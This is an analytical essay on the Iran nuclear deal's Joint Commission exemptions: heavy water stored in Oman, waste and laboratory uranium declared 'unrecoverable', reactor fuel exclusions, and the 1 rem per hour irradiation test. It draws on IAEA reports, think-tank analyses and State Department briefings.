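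About 50 tonnes of heavy water left Iran for Oman around Implementation Day. The decision's wording covered only this first transfer, but Iran sent another 20 tonnes to Oman in February and 11 in November. Albright and Stricker used IAEA reports to calculate Iran's heavy water stock with and without the material in Oman.

| Date in 2016 | In Iran (tonnes) | In Iran and Oman (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
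| 17 February | 130.9 | 180.9 |
| 24 February | 110.9 | 180.9 |
| 9 May | 116.7 | 186.7 |
| 30 August | 126.5 | 164.5 |
| 8 November | 130.1 | 130.1 to 168.1 |

The August total is lower because the United States had bought 32 tonnes. The November total is a range because it is unclear whether Russia had collected the other 38 tonnes by then.

In May, Iran was 13 tonnes under the 130-tonne limit on heavy water if only the stock in Iran counted, and 57 tonnes over it if the stock in Oman counted too. The IAEA reported Iran over the limit twice that year, by 0.9 tonnes in February and 0.1 tonnes in November, and each time Iran got back under it by sending more heavy water to Oman. These small excesses made news and drew questions at the State Department, while the much larger amount in Oman was within the rules.

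### The search for buyers

Heavy water was supposed to stay in Oman only briefly before being sold, but few customers wanted it. In April 2016 the United States agreed to buy 32 tonnes for $8.6 million. Energy Secretary Moniz hoped the purchase would show other buyers that the product was good and that trading with Iran was acceptable. A State Department spokeswoman, quoted by The Iran Primer, said the purchase would meet much of that year's American demand. Russia announced plans to buy 40 tonnes.

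Critics replied that Washington was paying Iran to comply with the deal. Senator Tom Cotton objected to giving taxpayers' money to Iran's nuclear program. Heinonen (2016) wrote that other countries had no duty to buy if Iran could find no buyer, since the market already had too much heavy water and uranium. Albright and Stricker pointed out that the Energy Department laboratory at Oak Ridge needed only six tonnes and had canceled an order with a Canadian company to make room for the Iranian product.

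Mull told Congress that the deal obliged Iran to sell its excess heavy water and deliver it abroad. The Institute for Science and International Security answered that Iran could have diluted it instead. The deal's text partly supports Mull, because it mentions only export. But the deal did not require Iran to produce a surplus, and the Arak plant was producing about 27 tonnes a year when inspectors had expected 16. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2019) blamed the Joint Commission for this, arguing that a cap that ignored heavy water stored abroad gave Iran a reason to make more. Because Iran could store heavy water abroad, the cap limited only how much it could keep at home, not how much it could make or own.

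The administration did not accept that the cap had changed. Answering questions in September 2016, John Kirby, another State Department spokesman, said that the Commission had not loosened any of Iran's commitments or granted exceptions that would let Iran keep excess material "that it could use in a breakout scenario" (Iran Watch, *State Department Spokesperson John Kirby Addresses ISIS Report on JCPOA Exemptions*, 2016). He acknowledged the February excess and said that Iran had corrected it quickly. After the second excess, in November, Toner stressed that Iran had not tried to hide it.

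Officials also said the heavy water could not stay in Oman permanently. According to Murphey (2016), in *U.N. Nuclear Watchdog Confirms Iran Shipped Sensitive Material Abroad*, the United States and its allies welcomed the shipment of 11 tonnes when the IAEA confirmed it in December, but insisted that the material still had to reach a foreign buyer. Salehi had said in November that an unnamed third country had already bought it, Space Daily reported in *Iran says 11 tonnes of heavy water sent to Oman*. But the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Fifth Iran Nuclear Deal Report* still counted 11 tonnes outside Iran as part of Iran's stock, which it put at 135.2 tonnes, including 124.2 inside the country.

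### Location, ownership and control

The uranium in Russia and the heavy water in Oman were both outside Iran, and neither counted toward a cap. Russia owned the uranium and decided what happened to it, while Iran still owned the heavy water and could choose whom to sell it to. Iran could also have asked for the heavy water back, although Oman would have had to agree to release it.

Location is easier to verify than ownership. Inspectors can measure what is in a country's tanks and seal what leaves, but ownership depends on contracts, which may be secret or disputed, as with the 11 tonnes that Salehi said Iran had sold. Iran could also have evaded a rule based only on ownership by selling its surplus to a friendly company and leaving it in a warehouse at Arak. The institute therefore proposed counting heavy water that was in Iran or that Iran controlled elsewhere. Under that rule, moving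 the surplus to Oman would not have lowered the total until someone bought it.

The importance of the difference depends on what Iran could do with the material once it came back. In 2016 Iran could have done very little with the heavy water. It had taken the core out of the Arak reactor and filled it with concrete, so it had no reactor to put the heavy water in, and building one would take years. This is the best argument for the Commission's decision, and it fits Kirby's test of whether the material could be used in a breakout.

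The same arrangement would have been much more dangerous for uranium. In their September 2016 report on the exemptions, Albright and Stricker wrote that a reviewer had asked whether Iran could use the heavy-water storage as a precedent and keep low-enriched uranium abroad without a buyer. The 5,060 centrifuges could produce roughly a bomb's worth of low-enriched uranium in a year. If Iran could have stored that output in Oman, it could have stayed under 300 kg at home while building up a stock a day or two away by sea. It could then have brought the uranium back and fed it straight into centrifuges that were already running.

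The deal's wording offered only limited protection against this. Paragraph 57 requires Iran to deliver surplus uranium to the foreign buyer, which seems to rule out storing it without one. But the heavy-water provision also mentioned delivery to a buyer, and the Commission had still let Iran wait. The stronger safeguard was that any similar decision on uranium would need the agreement of the United States and the Europeans, who had much more reason to refuse.

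Iran stored heavy water in Oman, but not its surplus uranium. The closest parallel for uranium was a separate arrangement that let Iran send fuel plates for the Tehran reactor abroad and get them back later. In May 2019 the United States stopped waiving sanctions for heavy-water storage and for exchanges of enriched uranium. Iran had 124.8 tonnes of heavy water that February, and the Arms Control Association's *Iran Announces Countermoves on Nuclear Deal* (2019) estimated that the stock could be close to 130 tonnes by the end of May.

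## Waste, laboratory traces and reference samples: the decision of 6 January 2016

The ship that left Bushehr in December 2015 carried uranium that Iran could collect and pack. Iran still had contaminated waste, traces of near-20% uranium in its laboratories, and the small reference samples that chemists and inspectors use to check their instruments. Read literally, the cap covered all the uranium in this material enriched to 3.67% or less, and the deal required Iran to export or dilute the near-20% uranium. On 6 January 2016 the Joint Commission approved Iran's plan for the material in a short decision, which stayed confidential until December 2016.

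The decision has five paragraphs. Paragraph 4 deals with flushing equipment that had handled near-20% uranium. The other four each exclude a class of material from the count. Their terms, given below, follow the French text that the IAEA circulated.

| Paragraph | Material | Enrichment | Conditions | Quantity limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solid low-level waste, existing and "equivalent future" | "Low-enriched", with no figure | No recovery facility for 15 years; storage under IAEA safeguards | None |
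| 2 | Liquid and sludge low-level waste, existing and "equivalent future" | Up to 3.67% | The same | None |
| 3 | Laboratory contamination | Near 20% | Only in facilities known to the IAEA for handling such uranium | None |
| 5 | Laboratory standards, reference sources and samples | Up to 5%, and near 20% | Use in IAEA safeguards work | 6 kg up to 5%; 1 kg near 20% |

### Solid, liquid and sludge waste

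Low-level waste is lightly contaminated material, such as used gloves and filters. Paragraph 1 excludes all such solid waste contaminated with low-enriched uranium as "unrecoverable". The decision gives no other reason, and it does not say who made that judgment or by what test. The practical reason is probably that a little uranium spread through many drums is hard to collect and of little use to a plant operator.

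Another option was to remove the waste from Iran. Heinonen, the former IAEA safeguards chief, expected Iran to decontaminate its equipment, solidify the waste and pack it for shipment to Russia. In FDD's *The IAEA's Latest Report Falls Short* (2016), he complained that the agency had not described any such effort.

The main condition bars Iran for 15 years from building or operating any facility, or part of a facility, capable of recovering low-enriched uranium from solid waste. The words "part of a facility" extend the ban to a recovery line added to a plant with another purpose. Iran must also store the waste under IAEA safeguards, so inspectors continue to account for the uranium in it. The cap was also meant to last 15 years, so the two restrictions would have ended at about the same time.

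Paragraph 2 applies the same terms to liquids and sludge. It also lets Iran solidify them for long-term storage, provided the process does not separate the uranium from the waste. Without that condition, Iran could have recovered uranium and called it waste treatment.

Paragraph 2 covers uranium enriched to at most 3.67%, while paragraph 1 refers only to low-enriched uranium, which normally means anything enriched to below 20%. Taken literally, paragraph 1 exempts solid waste containing near-20% uranium, a kilogram of which is equivalent to about six kilograms at 3.67%. The Commission probably did not intend this. Albright and Stricker, who revealed the exemption before the text was public, described it as covering uranium at about 3.5%, and so did the Wisconsin Project's *The Real Problem with Iran’s Nuclear Exemptions Is Secrecy*. But the Commission specified the enrichment everywhere else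 in the decision, and leaving it out here created an avoidable ambiguity.

The exclusion was permanent because it covered future waste, not only existing drums. Natanz would keep enriching uranium and producing waste, and each new batch would fall outside the cap without another decision. The text does not explain what makes future waste "equivalent" to the old.

The decision also does not distinguish waste from scrap, which counted toward the limit. Scrap is material rejected or left over from production, and it usually contains enough uranium to be worth reprocessing. In May 2016, the IAEA verified that Iran had downblended 5.9 kg of uranium in liquid and solid scrap to the natural level. If Iran had been able to classify the same material as low-level waste, it could have left the uranium out of the total without downblending it. Inspectors could challenge an implausible classification,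 but the decision set no uranium concentration below which scrap becomes waste.

### Near-20% uranium in laboratories

Paragraph 3 covers near-20% uranium left as contamination in laboratories. The Commission deemed this unrecoverable too, but attached fewer conditions. The paragraph does not ban recovery facilities, require storage or mention future contamination. It applies only in facilities that the IAEA knew had processed uranium of this kind. Near-20% uranium found anywhere else would not be exempt, and finding it there would raise the more serious question of what Iran had been doing.

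This departed from the strictest part of the deal, which required Iran to export or dilute its near-20% enriched uranium, including scrap and "other forms not in plates" that it could not make into reactor fuel. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Removing Stocks of Near 20 Percent Enriched Uranium* (2015) predicted a dispute over the provision's scope. The institute thought the provision reasonably covered all such uranium in scrap, waste and process equipment, and wanted the amount "reduced to near zero kilograms" by Implementation Day.

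"Near zero" leaves room for traces that nobody can remove from a laboratory, and the word "contamination" suggests a small quantity, but the decision sets no figure. A few grams would be irrelevant to a weapon, while ten kilograms would be about 8% of what one bomb requires. Albright and Stricker could not learn the amount or the basis for judging it unrecoverable. Elsewhere, the deal provided some of the missing protection through a 15-year ban on facilities for converting fuel plates or scrap back into UF6. The IAEA reported in May 2016 that Iran had not used any declared facility for that purpose or told the agency of a new one.

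### Standards and samples

Paragraph 5 lets Iran keep laboratory standards, reference sources and samples for use in the IAEA's safeguards work. Counting this material toward the 300 kilogram limit would have reduced the amount of other enriched uranium Iran could hold, even though the material is used to check Iran's compliance.

This is the only one of the four exclusions with limits on quantity: 6 kg of uranium enriched up to 5%, and 1 kg near 20%. The French text attaches these figures to calibration devices, which it gives as one example of the exempt material, so it is not entirely clear whether the limits also cover samples and other sources. Assuming they cover everything, the most uranium-235 Iran could hold under the paragraph is:

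- in 6 kg at 5%: 6 × 0.05 = 0.3 kg
- in 1 kg at 20%: 1 × 0.20 = 0.2 kg

The total, 0.5 kg, is 2% of the 25 kg of uranium-235 that one bomb takes.

Paragraph 5 covers laboratory standards, which are clean uranium of carefully measured enrichment, so it would have made no sense to call them "unrecoverable", and the paragraph does not use the word. The Commission exempted them from the 300 kilogram limit because of their purpose, but it capped how much Iran could have because they would be easy to use for something else. For waste, it relied on the difficulty of recovering the uranium and on a ban meant to preserve that difficulty. Both approaches are sensible, but the waste exemption had no further safeguard if the uranium proved easier to recover than the Commission thought.

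### "Unrecoverable" as a legal label

The decision uses "unrecoverable" as a legal status, not in the ordinary sense of uranium that nobody can get back. As punctuated in the French text, paragraphs 1 and 2 declare the whole class of waste unrecoverable, so inspectors do not have to sort what can be recovered from what cannot. The uranium does not count toward the stockpile as long as Iran observes the ban.

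A year later, the Commission applied the same label and the same kind of ban to uranium in the pipes at Isfahan. Albright, in *Comment on New Joint Commission Decision to Address Iran’s Hold Up Material*, pointed out that it was odd to forbid a plant for recovering uranium that was supposedly beyond recovery. The best explanation is that the uranium was beyond recovery only with the plants Iran had. Iran had no plant that could recover uranium from a drum of filters, and the ban was supposed to keep it from acquiring one.

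On this reading, the ban would delay a breakout. The institute had made the same point in 2015 about the deal's ban on converting scrap back to UF6, arguing that a state that decided to break out would have to build the plant before it could use the uranium. Inspectors might also notice the construction. The ban was useful for this delay and possible warning, since a state racing for a bomb would be unlikely to obey it.

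How much delay depends on what Iran could already do, and it was not starting from nothing. According to the IAEA (2015), Iran had been recovering uranium from solid and liquid scrap since 16 September 2015, less than four months before the decision. Albright and Kelleher-Vergantini (2015), in *Taking Stock of Iran’s Near 20 Percent LEU*, followed the near-20% material through the process between August and November:

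| Near-20% uranium in scrap and waste | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fed into the recovery process | 95.9 kg |
| Recovered as oxide powder | 44.7 kg |
| Left in new liquid and solid scrap | 11.8 kg |
| Still in the process | 39.4 kg |

Iran had recovered 79% of the 56.5 kg that had gone through the process. It wanted the uranium for reactor fuel, and the work was legal at the time. Iran therefore had people with recent experience of recovering enriched uranium from material that an outsider might have written off, although the results do not transfer directly to low-level waste, which holds far less uranium for its bulk. The January decision does not specify what would happen to the scrap line, or whether the line counted as a facility capable of recovering uranium from waste.

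European accounting rules reclassify waste after an operator treats it. The regulation reproduced by Lexploria separates waste stored where "it can be retrieved" from "conditioned waste", which the operator has treated, for example by setting it in glass, cement or bitumen, so that it is no longer suitable for nuclear use. The operator also has to measure the uranium or estimate it from measurements. The Commission allowed Iran to solidify its liquid waste, but the exemption did not require Iran to do so or to dilute the uranium. Albright noted that the waste had not undergone "downblending of any type".

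Requiring treatment first would have taken longer, and Implementation Day was ten days away. It would also have made the label depend less on Iran's promise. Uranium can still be recovered from cement, but a government that changed its policy would have to do extra work to recover it.

### Did the cap cover only usable uranium?

In their account of the exemptions, published on 1 September 2016, Albright and Stricker quoted an unnamed senior official who said that the uranium in the waste would have put Iran over 300 kg if the Commission had not exempted it. Iran and its allies might consider the uranium not worth recovering, they argued, but in a crisis a country set on making highly enriched uranium "may make an entirely different calculation" and put considerable effort into recovering it.

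The State Department answered that afternoon. In the briefing transcript published by Iran Watch, Kirby said that the deal limited Iran to 300 kg of low-enriched uranium that was "usable" for making fissile material, and that Iran had never exceeded that limit. One reporter read him the sentence from the agreement, which covers UF6 "or the equivalent in other chemical forms", and pointed out that it does not contain the word "usable". Another asked whether the parties had a list of usable forms. Kirby said he was not a nuclear expert, but that some forms of the material could not be enriched further. Asked whether Iran had stayed under 300 kg "in any form", he repeated that Iran had not exceeded the limit and declined to say more.

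Albright and Stricker's claim was about what the total would have been without the decision, and Kirby was describing the total with it applied, so both could be right. They disagreed about whether the limit had always covered only usable uranium. If it had, the Commission had changed nothing.

The text of the deal offers only limited support for Kirby's position. Its test of whether Iran could readily turn material back into UF6 applies to reactor fuel made in Iran. The drafters wrote an exception for that fuel into the deal and assigned a technical working group to apply it. They did neither for waste, and according to Albright and Stricker, the Commission granted the exemption without going through the working group.

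The decision does not fit Kirby's rule well. Paragraph 5 excludes up to 7 kg of usable uranium, and scrap stayed in the count even though it needs processing before anyone can enrich it. Usability roughly explains why the Commission excluded waste and laboratory contamination, but it was not the rule for the whole stockpile. Kirby said he was not privy to the Commission's work, which may explain the mismatch.

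A week later, Albright and Stricker wrote in *In Response to Reactions over our JCPOA Exemptions Paper* that the usability argument "may or may not be" defensible, and asked who had decided that the uranium was unusable and on what technical basis. They also reported that government officials had told them to call the decisions "exemptions", not "exceptions". Kirby had denied at the podium that there were any exceptions and had declined to say whether there were exemptions.

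### How much uranium was in the waste?

No official figure shows whether Iran would have exceeded the limit on Implementation Day without the decision on waste. The IAEA confirmed that day that the stock was within 300 kg and attributed this to downblending and exports, without mentioning the decision. Its next report gave no inventories either, though Heinonen wrote that Iran had held substantial amounts of uranium in hold-up, waste and scrap in December. The senior official's claim is still plausible. Albright and Stricker thought that another 100 to 200 kg of low-enriched uranium was in the Isfahan plant, and in January 2016 that material still counted. It alone would have taken up at least a third of the 300 kg.

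Much better figures are available for early 2017. The counted stock was 101.7 kg of uranium on 18 February, according to the IAEA report carried by IRNA (2017). By then the Commission had also excluded the hold-up at Isfahan, which the IAEA (2017) gave as 99.9 kg. Together these come to 201.6 kg, against a limit of 202.8 kg, so anything more than 1.2 kg of uranium in all of Iran's waste, laboratories and calibration samples would have taken the full total over the cap. The Institute for Science and International Security wrote that March that the stock would have exceeded 300 kg of UF6 if all the low-enriched uranium had been included, which was almost certainly correct.

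Estimates of the waste are rough. RFE/RL's *Iran, World Powers Release Restricted Nuclear Documents* (2016) said Iran had over 100 kg of contaminated waste, liquid and solid together, when the parties agreed the deal, and that some of it remained. Global News' *Iran nuclear deal documents released by world powers* and the Financial Tribune of Tehran carried the same sentence almost word for word, so the three reports amount to one source. The figure could be the weight of the waste or of the uranium in it. If it is the weight of the waste, and a tenth of that was uranium, there would be only about 10 kg of uranium.

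The other estimate comes from a former IAEA safeguards official who had worked with Iranian waste. He told Albright and Stricker that the exempted uranium could exceed 100 kg, "perhaps considerably so", most of it in sludge and in chemical traps at the enrichment plants. They put the waste at around 1% of the roughly 16,000 kg of low-enriched UF6 that Iran had produced, which would be 160 kg of UF6 containing 108 kg of uranium. They and the official considered the analysis preliminary.

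One bomb takes about 740 to 840 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67%. The figures in the table are calculated as if Iran could recover all the uranium in the waste, which it could not.

| Uranium in the waste | Share of a bomb's worth | Together with a stock at the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | 1% | 25–29% |
| 108 kg | 13–15% | 37–42% |
| 300 kg | 36–41% | 60–68% |

The 540 to 640 kg needed to complete a bomb's worth would have been 5% to 6% of everything Iran had ever enriched, and at least five times the former official's starting figure. The centrifuges Iran kept could make roughly a bomb's worth of low-enriched uranium in a year. If 100 kg from the waste had been ready to feed into them, it would have saved six to seven weeks of enrichment, or less if Iran had installed more centrifuges. Iran would have had to build a plant and process large volumes of sludge to recover that 100 kg, which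 could easily have taken longer than making the same amount from natural uranium at Natanz.

So Kirby had good grounds for saying that the exemptions gave Iran nothing it could use in a breakout, or at least nothing that would change the one-year estimate. Albright and Stricker objected that people who called the amount too small to matter had offered no basis for the claim. That objection was fair in September 2016, since no government had published the figures. But even twice the amount they estimated would not bring Iran much closer to a bomb.

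The open-ended wording is a better reason for concern. If 1% of the centrifuges' output went into waste, the exempt material would grow by seven or eight kilograms of uranium a year, or 110 to 125 kg over 15 years. Starting from 108 kg, Iran would end the period with a quarter to a third of a bomb's worth of uncounted material in storage. That amount is still modest, and inspectors would see it building up. A ceiling like the one for calibration samples would have burdened Iran little and forced the Commission to review the exemption if the waste grew faster than expected.

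Albright and Stricker worried more about precedent. They wrote that exempting the waste, even if the quantity was small, would make it harder to refuse Iran the next time. Any member of the Commission could still block a request, so the precedent was not binding. But Iran was already asking for more, and in January 2017 the Commission declared the uranium in the Isfahan equipment unrecoverable as well. This time it required Iran to run depleted uranium through the equipment first, which Albright called an improvement on how the Commission had handled the waste.

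## Reactor fuel: when enriched uranium stops counting

A state could recover far more uranium from reactor fuel than from the waste that the Joint Commission excluded in January 2016, which was dirty and hard to collect. The fuel is clean uranium of known enrichment, packed in numbered metal assemblies. The deal still left most of the fuel in Iran out of the 300 kilogram limit, because Iran could not have run a power reactor under it. One assembly for a reactor like the one at Bushehr contains more than 400 kg of uranium, about twice the amount of uranium allowed under the cap, and the core holds 163 assemblies.

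### Fuel from abroad

Paragraph 59 of Annex I, in the EEAS text, exempts from the limit fuel assemblies that Russia designed, made and licensed for the reactors it supplied. It also exempts fuel from other foreign makers if the fuel is for Iran's research or power reactors and both the supplier and the Iranian authorities certify that it meets international standards. The exemption covers the first core of the redesigned reactor at Arak, about 350 kg of UO2 enriched to at most 3.67%. That core would contain 308 kg of uranium, about one and a half times the cap when both are measured by uranium content.

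Neither exemption depends on how hard the uranium would be to recover. Fresh power-reactor fuel is mostly pure oxide in metal tubes, and a state could cut the tubes open and turn the oxide back into gas. Bushehr's core alone holds around 70 tonnes of uranium, more than 300 times the cap, which makes this by far the largest exclusion in the deal. However, inspectors can count the assemblies, and Iran would have to give up the reactor's electricity to use its fuel for a bomb. Fuel that has spent time in the core is also intensely radioactive, and Iran said in paragraph 17 that it intended to send all spent fuel out of the country.

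### Fuel made in Iran

Iran also wanted to make its own fuel, and paragraph 59 does set a recovery test for that fuel. Iranian-made fuel counts toward the limit unless it meets international standards and a Technical Working Group of the Joint Commission agrees that it "cannot be readily reconverted into UF6". The same test applies to intermediate products, such as pellets not yet made into assemblies. The group had a year to develop objective criteria.

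The paragraph gives two examples of acceptable evidence. One is impurities in the fuel, such as burnable poisons, which fuel makers add to absorb neutrons and even out the reaction over time. The other is a chemical form that a plant could not easily convert to UF6 without dissolving and purifying it first.

A plant can convert pure uranium dioxide to UF6 by reacting the powder with hydrogen fluoride and then with fluorine. If the oxide contains gadolinium, a common burnable poison, the plant would normally first dissolve it in nitric acid, extract the uranium and turn it back into oxide. Conversion plants use the same steps to clean up mined uranium, and Iran had such a plant at Isfahan. So even if Iran had the skills to recover the uranium, fuel could pass the test because recovery would need more equipment and take longer, though the paragraph does not specify how much longer.

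The IAEA was also to monitor how Iran made the fuel and check that the fuel and its intermediate products matched the process the working group had approved. Monitoring production makes sense because an inspector can't easily take a sample from a pellet once it is inside a welded rod.

The deal is less clear about who gives the approval. Annex I assigns it to the working group, while Annex IV (EEAS, *Joint Commission*) assigns it to the Commission, acting at Iran's request. In September 2016, Albright and Stricker reported that the Commission had only recently created a working group to consider further exemptions for low-enriched uranium.

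Some Iranian fuel evidently still lacked approval two years later. In August 2018 the IAEA was still counting 4.3 kg of uranium in fuel assemblies and rods as part of Iran's 139.4 kg stock. That amount fitted under the cap, but a full reload for Arak would not have. Iran could make its own fuel for that reactor only if the working group agreed to leave it out of the count.

### The near-20% uranium in late 2015

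The United States supplied the 5-megawatt Tehran Research Reactor in 1967 with highly enriched fuel, and Argentina converted it to low-enriched uranium in 1987, according to *Tehran Research Reactor (TRR)*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit in Washington. By 2009 the reactor was expected to run out of fuel within a few years. A proposed fuel exchange with Russia and France did not go ahead, and Iran began enriching uranium to near 20% itself.

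The fuel consists of thin plates. A plant mixes uranium oxide (U3O8) with aluminum powder and seals the mixture between aluminum sheets. A standard assembly has 19 plates, according to the IAEA (2021). Iran made the uranium much faster than the plates, and under paragraph 58 it could keep only what it had turned into plates. The table gives estimates in kilograms of uranium, with July figures from the Institute for Science and International Security and November figures from Albright and Kelleher-Vergantini.

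| Near-20% uranium | July 2015 | November 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| In reactor fuel | 60 kg | 51.5 kg |
| Oxide powder | 43 kg | 51.5 kg |
| Scrap, waste and material in process | 125 kg | 124.6 kg |
| Total | 228 kg | 227.6 kg |

The July figure for fuel may have been too high, since Albright had told the Senate a few weeks earlier that the amount was about 50 kg. Either way, no more than about a quarter of the uranium was in fuel. One bomb requires about 130 kg of uranium enriched to 20%, so the 176 kg outside the fuel in November was more than enough for one, if Iran could have recovered it all.

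The institute wanted all the scrap out of Iran before Implementation Day. It expected Iran to argue that defective plates could stay because they were still plates. The institute answered that defective plates were not fuel, and paragraph 58 supports this view by requiring Iran to send scrap plates abroad. The institute also thought Iran had little reason to keep scrap, because the deal let it buy replacement fuel at market prices.

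### Five kilograms at a time

Unfinished plates were a harder case because they were not yet fuel, but Iran had already done much of the work on them and would need them later. On 24 December 2015, four days before the ship left Bushehr, the Joint Commission approved an Iranian plan to send the plates abroad and bring them back gradually.

Before Implementation Day, Iran had to send abroad all its partly finished plates and the "mini-plates" for targets, the pieces of uranium that a reactor irradiates to make medical isotopes. It would receive natural uranium in exchange and repay its value in proportion to the plates returned. The plates and mini-plates could come back only in batches of at most 5 kg of U3O8, and only to be made into finished fuel or targets.

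Iran could ask for the first increment immediately after Implementation Day. Before each later increment, the IAEA had to verify that Iran had turned the previous one into finished fuel or targets, and that the finished items in Iran had been irradiated in the reactor. Iran also had to send away any new scrap that was not in plates. The IAEA would then notify the Commission and the states involved in the return.

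The limit is on the weight of the oxide, which is 84.8% uranium:

- uranium in one increment: 5 × 0.848 = 4.24 kg
- uranium-235, at 19.75%: 4.24 × 0.1975 = 0.84 kg
- share of the 25 kg that one bomb takes: 3.3%

An increment is enough for about three standard assemblies, judging by six scrap plates that the IAEA later found to contain 0.43 kg of uranium, or about 72 grams each. If Iran had kept an increment instead of making fuel from it, it would have gained a thirtieth of the uranium needed for a bomb and lost access to everything still abroad. The plates could come back only after a check on what Iran had done with the last increment, a protection that the heavy-water arrangement lacked.

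The conditions were also stricter than those the deal set for new fuel material. If Iran could not find a commercial supplier, paragraph 60 obliged the other parties to provide 19.75% oxide, also in increments of about 5 kg. They could release the next increment once Iran had mixed the last one with aluminum or made it into targets. For the returning plates, the Commission required finished fuel and required Iran to irradiate it.

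Russia stored the plates, and in February 2017 Iran reported receiving 5 kg of 20% uranium from Russia, along with 149 tons of yellowcake, according to Tasnim News Agency's *Iran Receives Yellowcake, Enriched Uranium from Russia* (2017). A Russian government statement, republished as Iran Watch's *Press Release on the Progress of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2018), also dates the first return to early 2017 and adds that a second was in preparation that August. In Financial Tribune's *Russia to Deliver 2nd Batch of Enriched Uranium for Tehran Nuclear Reactor*, the Iranian spokesman Kamalvandi put the first return "nearly seven months ago", which would be early 2018. The Tasnim report from the time makes the Russian date more likely.

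Kamalvandi said Iran had sent the material to Russia in ten batches, each enough for nearly a year. Ten full increments would contain 42 kg of uranium, about a third of what one bomb requires at that enrichment. The first two were at least 18 months apart, and at that pace Iran would have needed well over a decade to get all the material back.

### What 1 rem per hour means

Fresh uranium fuel is only weakly radioactive, so workers can handle it with gloves. In a reactor, uranium-235 atoms split into fragments, many of which give off penetrating gamma rays for days, years or decades. Anyone who wants to recover the uranium afterward has to work behind shielding to separate it from these fission products.

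The decision of 24 December required Iran to irradiate all its new fuel assemblies until each gave off at least 1 rem per hour, measured one meter away in air, and to keep them above that level for 15 years after Implementation Day. A rem is a unit of radiation dose adjusted for harm to the body. In the November 2015 estimate, only about 20 kg of the 51.5 kg in fuel had been in the reactor. Iran therefore had 23 days to irradiate the other 31.5 kg, roughly 23 assemblies' worth, and any fuel it had finished since.

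Rules on guarding nuclear material commonly treat fuel as "self-protecting" once its radiation reaches 100 rem per hour at one meter, a hundred times the Commission's figure. The table shows how long a person standing one meter away would take to receive various doses.

| Dose | At 1 rem per hour | At 100 rem per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 rem, the US annual limit for radiation workers | 5 hours | 3 minutes |
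| 100 rem, roughly where radiation sickness begins | 100 hours | 1 hour |
| 400 rem, which kills about half of people without treatment | 400 hours | 4 hours |

A thief could carry off a fuel assembly at 1 rem per hour without feeling ill, and at 100 rem per hour would be in serious danger within hours. The higher standard is meant to deter thieves, but Iran already had the fuel, and a government has engineers, remote tools and lead shielding to handle it. About two centimeters of lead stops nine-tenths of the gamma rays from cesium-137, one of the main long-lived fission products, so reducing the dose from 100 rem per hour to 1 takes only a few centimeters of lead.

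Iran also had hot cells, shielded rooms for working with radioactive material. The deal limited them to 6 cubic meters unless the Commission approved larger ones. In January 2016 the Commission let Iran keep using 19 larger cells, the biggest about 47 cubic meters each, according to the documents the IAEA circulated. Iran could use them only to produce isotopes and, in some of them, to run tests that leave the fuel intact. Inspectors had to keep verifying this.

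A dose rate of 1 rem per hour is a weak physical barrier, but it still adds work, because fission products would contaminate the centrifuges and everything else the uranium passed through unless Iran removed them first. Irradiated fuel is also legally restricted. Annex I defines spent fuel to include "all types of irradiated fuel", and for 15 years it bars Iran from reprocessing such fuel or building plants to separate uranium from it, with an exception for isotope production. Even a short time in the reactor was therefore enough to bring an assembly under the reprocessing ban. Inspectors could check the dose rate with a simple instrument, without opening the fuel or judging how difficult the chemical separation would be.

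### Why the dose has to be renewed

Radiation from fission products fades quickly at first, because the short-lived ones give off most of it. After a brief irradiation, the dose rate falls roughly in proportion to t^(−1.2), where t is the time since the fuel left the reactor. Suppose an assembly gives off 100 rem per hour after one day:

- after one week: about 10 rem per hour
- after seven weeks: about 1 rem per hour
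- after a year: about 0.1 rem per hour

An assembly that Iran irradiated briefly to meet the January deadline could have fallen below 1 rem per hour within months. The decision therefore required Iran to irradiate fuel again "as necessary". Longer irradiation keeps an assembly above that level for longer because it builds up cesium-137, which has a half-life of 30 years and loses only about 30% of its activity in 15. By a rough calculation, two or three of the 270 grams of uranium-235 in a standard assembly would have to fission to keep it above 1 rem per hour for the full 15 years. Fuel could therefore meet the condition with about 99% of its uranium-235 left.

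Because the dose fades, inspectors also had to keep measuring it. The IAEA confirmed in August 2018 that all irradiated fuel assemblies for the reactor measured at least 1 rem per hour. It confirmed this again on 13 February 2021, ten days before Iran stopped applying the deal's additional transparency measures.

### The decision of 18 December 2016

A year after the decision on the plates, the Commission applied the same dose test to low-enriched uranium. Uranium enriched up to 3.67% in any form, including pellets, rods, assemblies and targets, does not count toward the stockpile once Iran has tested or irradiated it in the Tehran reactor. The IAEA has to verify that the uranium's dose rate stays at or above 1 rem per hour at one meter until 15 years after Implementation Day.

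Iran had a practical reason to want this decision. It was allowed to test fuel in the Tehran reactor, and it needed to test designs for Arak. Without the decision, every test piece would have counted toward the 300 kg limit, even after it had become radioactive.

The decision also gave Iran a way around the working group. A pellet of pure oxide could have trouble passing the test in paragraph 59, because it contains no impurities and a plant can convert it to UF6 fairly directly. After enough time in the reactor, the same pellet would stop counting toward the limit without meeting any manufacturing standard or needing the group's approval. This is defensible, since fission products are impurities that a plant would have to remove. But the Commission replaced a judgment about chemistry with a single number, 1 rem, and did not publish its reasons for choosing it.

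The decision does not limit the quantity of test fuel, but in practice the reactor's size does, because a 5-megawatt research reactor has little room for test fuel alongside its own.

Under the dose condition, a test piece whose radiation fell below 1 rem per hour would no longer qualify for the exemption, and Iran's counted stock would presumably rise even though Iran had produced no more enriched uranium. In August 2018 the stock was 63 kg of uranium below the cap, so a few rods losing their exemption would not have caused a breach, but they could have if the stock had been close to the limit.

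### The scrap plates

In April 2021 Iran recovered uranium from fuel plates that had never been in the reactor. Inspectors at the Isfahan plate plant verified on 7 April that Iran had dissolved six scrap plates containing 0.43 kg of uranium enriched up to 20%, the IAEA reported. Iran had extracted the uranium as a nitrate solution and converted it to ammonium uranyl carbonate, a solid. It planned to turn this into oxide for targets to produce medical molybdenum.

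The plates contained less than 0.1 kg of uranium-235, and Iran did not turn any of it into UF6. But it had dissolved and purified the uranium, the steps that paragraph 59 treats as an obstacle to reconversion. Reuters' *UN atomic watchdog reports new Iranian breach of nuclear deal* (2021) cites two diplomats who called this a breach, and reports that the parties had excluded such plates from the stockpile as "unrecoverable". Albright told Reuters that exempting the scrap was "probably not a good idea".

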